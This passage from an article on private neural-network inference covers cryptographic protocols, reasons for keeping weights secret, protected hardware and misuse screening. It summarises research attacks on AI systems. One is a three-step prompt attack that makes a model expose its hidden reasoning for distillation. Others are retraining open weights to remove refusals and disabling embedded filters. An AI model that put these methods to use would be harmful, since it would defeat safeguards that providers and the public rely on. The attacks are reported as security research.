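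Chen and colleagues point out a more serious limit. Fusion checks whether the answers are right, but a server can steal the input and still return the right answers. In the Delphi example, the garbled circuit computes 22, subtracts the client's mask of 70 and gives the server 49. A cheating server can prepare the labels so that the circuit always treats the mask as 0, whatever the client enters. The server then receives 22, the true intermediate value, and can run the rest of the network on unencrypted numbers. To hide this, it sets the last layer's weights to zero, so that the protocol's own result is zero, and adds the correct prediction to its share, so the client gets the right answer and sees nothing wrong.

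Conan prevents this by having the server first commit to its weights, using the same kind of tag as Muse but with the client holding the key. The server then proves that these weights reach the promised accuracy on a test set the client chooses. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing else. For predictions, the client garbles the circuits and the server evaluates them, which reverses the roles in Muse. Both systems give evaluation to the party that might cheat, because the evaluator of a garbled circuit has little room to do so.

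The accuracy proof takes less than 75 seconds and is needed only once per model. Over a simulated long-distance connection, each prediction on the CIFAR-10 network then takes about 76 seconds. On a faster connection, Conan was 67 times faster than Overdrive on the same task.

Fusion and Conan assume a semi-honest client, so neither protects the weights against the attack that motivated Muse. A company worried about theft of its weights would choose Muse or one of its successors, while a customer who distrusts the company would prefer Conan. If neither trusts the other, they need a protocol such as Overdrive, the slow baseline that Muse and Conan were designed to outperform.

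A third party can also leak the company's weights to a client. Sperling and Kulkarni (2025), in *SONNI*, consider a company that rents a server and gives it the weights in encrypted form. The server is supposed to return an encrypted prediction to the client, but it can return the encrypted weights instead. The company then helps the client decrypt them because it cannot see what the ciphertext contains. To guard against this, the company hides a few test computations among the real ones and helps with decryption only after the client has shown that the test results are correct. On a small model with 32,000 parameters, the tests used 0.2% of the system's capacity.

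For language models, *Maverick* (2026) lets the client check the server's matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation. In a mode for users who don't need to hide their prompts, the server streams the result of every multiplication to the client, which repeats the remaining steps and verifies the results as they arrive. A client that sees each linear layer's inputs and outputs can solve for the layer's weights, so this mode only suits models whose weights are not secret.

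## Why secret weights matter, and other ways to protect them

Delphi and Muse use much more computation and communication than ordinary inference to keep a model's weights from its clients. Some developers instead publish their weights, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Whether private inference is worth the overhead depends partly on what a company loses if its weights leak.

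### Reasons for secrecy

One loss when weights are copied is the money spent on training them. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, at about $170 million. Anyone with a copy of such weights can offer the same service without paying for the training. But a high training cost doesn't always lead a company to keep weights secret, since Meta trained this model and released the weights itself.

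Weights can also contain pieces of the training data. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) gave models a passage from a book and computed the probability that they would continue it word for word. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost completely, but even the largest models had not memorised most of the books tested. A medical record that appears once in the training data is probably harder to recover than a famous novel. The method needs the exact probability of each token, which anyone with the weights can calculate, but hosted services usually reveal few or none of these probabilities.

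Third, weights make it easier to fool the model. Someone who has them can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output, and use them to find an input that the model gets wrong. A burglar with the weights of a home camera's network could search in private for a printed pattern that stops it from recognising a person. Without the weights, the burglar would have to send the company many trial images, and the company might notice.

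Leaked language models can also be misused. The provider of a hosted model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen what users send and close accounts. Someone who has the weights can train away the refusals and avoid the screening and account closures. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how dangerous such retraining could make it, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained it to be as capable as possible at biological threat tasks and hacking challenges. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and added little to what other open-weight models could do. The harm from a leak therefore depends on how much more capable the leaked model is than those already available.

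Closed models now have only a short lead over open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capabilities index. The lag is longer for hacking skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind closed models.

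If these lags persist, keeping weights secret delays misuse by months but doesn't prevent it. The delay can still be useful, for example if defenders use the closed model to find and fix software flaws before attackers have anything comparable. The other reasons for secrecy depend less on the lag. For example, a leak of a hospital's own model might reveal patient records, which the release of a better open-weight model would not.

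### Theft from the server

Delphi and Muse hide the weights only from clients. The server multiplies by the weights in every linear layer, so it stores them in readable form, and an intruder who gets into the server can copy them without breaking any cryptography.

Companies defend against this with ordinary computer security. When Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Weights are very large files, so a limit gives the company time to notice a theft. At 100 megabits per second, for instance, copying a terabyte takes about 22 hours.

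Private inference would make such a limit harder to enforce. Muse's tens of gigabytes of traffic per image look mostly random. A company that sends its customers that much data would have more trouble spotting stolen weights in it.

### Extraction through predictions

Private inference does not prevent model extraction, which Mishra and colleagues treat as a complementary problem that needs its own defences. Private inference may even weaken those defences, because a Delphi server can only count queries and cannot read them to look for patterns typical of extraction.

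A competitor usually doesn't need a language model's exact weights. It can use **distillation**, which trains a new "student" model on the existing model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account's queries would have to be very strict to stop such a campaign.

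The most useful training material is often the model's reasoning, the intermediate text it writes before answering. Many companies therefore hide the reasoning and show only a summary. Popa's group tested whether this works, with researchers at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan. Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, developed an attack that uses nothing but prompts:

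1. The attacker asks another model, one that runs on the attacker's own computer, to solve a few problems and write out its reasoning.
2. The attacker wraps these worked examples in formatting normally used for computer code and puts them in front of a new question.
3. The target model continues the pattern and writes its reasoning in the visible answer.

Three examples in a simple code block worked best. Lu and colleagues checked whether the visible text matched the hidden reasoning using a standard measure of text overlap, where 1 means identical. The overlap was 0.13 when they asked the model to repeat its reasoning and 0.48 with the attack. The attack also changed how the model reasoned, so the visible text was only a partial copy of what the model would normally have written.

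The exposed reasoning was still good training material. A student model trained on it scored 96.7% as high as one trained on the true hidden reasoning, about twice as high as one trained on answers alone, and 1.25 times as high as one trained on summaries. These ratios imply that summaries get a student to roughly three quarters of the full level, so a company that shows them gives away much of the training benefit even if nobody attacks it.

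Lu and colleagues ran these tests on two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, whose hidden reasoning they could record for comparison. They did not try the attack on commercial services, whose terms forbid it, so its success rate there is unknown. The worked examples also came from Qwen3-14B, which may have made the attack easier on that model than on an unfamiliar one.

### Protected hardware

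Protected hardware, also called a trusted execution environment or an enclave, is a processor area that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts everything it writes to memory and decrypts it only inside the protected area. The model then runs on ordinary numbers, with no secret sharing or garbled circuits.

The client needs to know that it is talking to such a processor and not to an ordinary computer. It finds out through **remote attestation**:

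1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The client checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of software it trusts.
4. If both are right, the client encrypts its input so that only the protected area can read it.

The model's owner can run the same check before sending the weights. Unlike Delphi and Muse, protected hardware can therefore guard against a thief who breaks into the server's other software. AMD's *From Risk to Resilience* (2026), a white paper on the company's protected processors and Opaque's software, promises isolation even from privileged administrators, without changes to existing applications.

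Its greatest advantage is speed. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured the overhead in *Confidential LLM Inference*. Language models on Nvidia's H100 graphics processor produced 4–8% less text per second with the protection on, and the loss shrank as the inputs and batches grew. Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters lost less than 10% of their speed on Intel's protected processors.

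The LLaMA-7B system that Chen and colleagues cite takes nearly 14 minutes per token, so an answer of 500 tokens would take almost five days and use 2.8 terabytes of traffic. On protected hardware, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take about eleven. The two measurements used different machines, so the ratio is only rough, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for serving language models on widely available protected hardware, describes such hardware as far more practical than cryptography for this purpose.

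### Attacks on the hardware

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that protected hardware is faster, but object that users must trust its manufacturer and that it is vulnerable to side-channel attacks. Users cannot inspect the inside of a chip, whereas anyone can study the mathematical problems on which Delphi's security proof rests. Side-channel attacks infer a secret from outside observations that depend on it, such as timing, power use or memory access patterns.

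Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) demonstrated an attack of this kind in *TEE.fail*. They built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's memory and its main board and records the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but the same value written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can see when a value repeats. By watching the traffic while the processor signed a message, they worked out secret signing keys, including keys used for Intel's attestation.

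An attacker who has an attestation key can sign a false statement that an ordinary computer is protected. The client's check then succeeds, and the client sends its data to a machine the attacker can read. Chuang and colleagues showed that the attack also undermines attestation for Nvidia's protected graphics processors, because these rely on a protected main processor.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. Their position is reasonable if the customer mainly fears remote attacks by hackers or employees, but less reassuring if the customer distrusts the company that runs the data centre, because that company can open its own servers. Delphi's guarantee against a semi-honest server doesn't depend on who has physical access to the machine.

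### Services that use it

Several companies nevertheless run AI services on such hardware. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone, and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. Both companies aim to keep users' data from their own staff, even those with full administrative access to the servers.

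Apple documents its design in detail. It publishes the software that runs on the servers and records a fingerprint of each version in a public log. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers that prove they are running a version from the log. The servers delete the data after answering, and the software leaves out the remote login tools that administrators normally use. Outsiders can check what the software does, but they still have to trust the chips, which Apple also designs. According to *OpenPcc*, Google's equivalent service is difficult to verify because its software is closed, and Anthropic's white paper on the approach gives only a high-level overview.

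Popa has worked on both cryptography and protected hardware. She co-founded Opaque Systems with Ion Stoica, another Berkeley professor. Kovacs (2026) writes in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* that Opaque's technology lets AI systems use sensitive data while the underlying hardware protects it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the platform uses attestation to prove that Opaque itself cannot see its customers' data. In May 2026, Opaque also bought technology for homomorphic encryption and for computation shared between several parties.

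Anthropic agreed to buy Opaque in October 2026, according to *Startup co-fondat de românii Raluca Ada Popa și Ion Stoica* (Georgescu and Cozmei, 2026). A Japanese report, *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* (三村, 2026), describes a narrower deal in which Anthropic takes on the team while Opaque prepares to close its business. LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) says Anthropic aims to improve security for AI agents, which carry out tasks with a customer's data and software, and mentions homomorphic encryption as a further possibility.

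Popa's university group has also combined the two approaches in Opal, a 2026 system that the newsletter darkmatter describes in *darkmatter TL;DR #14*. Opal stores a personal assistant's memory of emails and documents. Protected hardware handles the computationally heavy reasoning, but the full collection is too large for it and sits on an ordinary disk. Even if the disk is encrypted, the operator could still learn something from which records the assistant fetches. Opal closes this side channel with oblivious RAM, a cryptographic technique that makes the sequence of disk accesses look the same whatever the question.

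### Screening for misuse

Hiding requests from the company also hides harmful ones. Delphi's proof implies that a filter on the server can't use the protocol's messages to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because such a filter could also tell real messages from simulated ones, which the proof rules out.

Some safeguards would work even under encryption. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests would still refuse them, and a company could build a filter into the network so that the protocol computes both together. The filter would add to the protocol's already heavy computation and communication. In Delphi, though not in Muse, a cheating client might be able to switch off the filter by shifting the numbers inside it.

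A filter that judges each request separately misses misuse spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts. Detecting it requires keeping data from those sessions for a time and comparing it. Anthropic therefore introduced 30-day data retention with its Claude Fable 5 model, but many customers in regulated industries found the retention difficult to accept.

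Popa also works on preventing the misuse of AI models. In May 2026, she gave a talk on Google's model, *Securing Gemini from Cyberattack Misuse*, in a session on operational experience at the ACM CAIS conference.

OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed similar compromises, in which software examines the requests but the company's staff do not. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related interactions. The customer keeps the data on its own infrastructure or, in a planned option, on OpenAI's servers under keys that only the customer holds. If the system finds a problem, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, and the customer decides whether to share anything more. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because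 US law requires it to report such material.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this plan with Anthropic's retention rule. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced its own alternative, which lets customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of misuse such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff investigate. This suits a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen password, but it would be a weaker safeguard if the people receiving the alerts were misusing the model.

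Both systems need software that can read the requests, so neither offers what Delphi does. Customers must trust that this software passes on only what the company says it does. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could check the company's central claim until it published the technical details, which it planned to do in September 2026.

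Protected hardware could let customers check such claims. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that privacy and safety need not be a trade-off. If the filter runs inside protected hardware, attestation can show customers exactly which software reads their requests and what it can send out. Tetali lists several unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because a company has to change its filters often as new kinds of misuse appear, and each change produces a new fingerprint. Someone the customer trusts would have to inspect every version, since any of them could contain code that copies the requests out.
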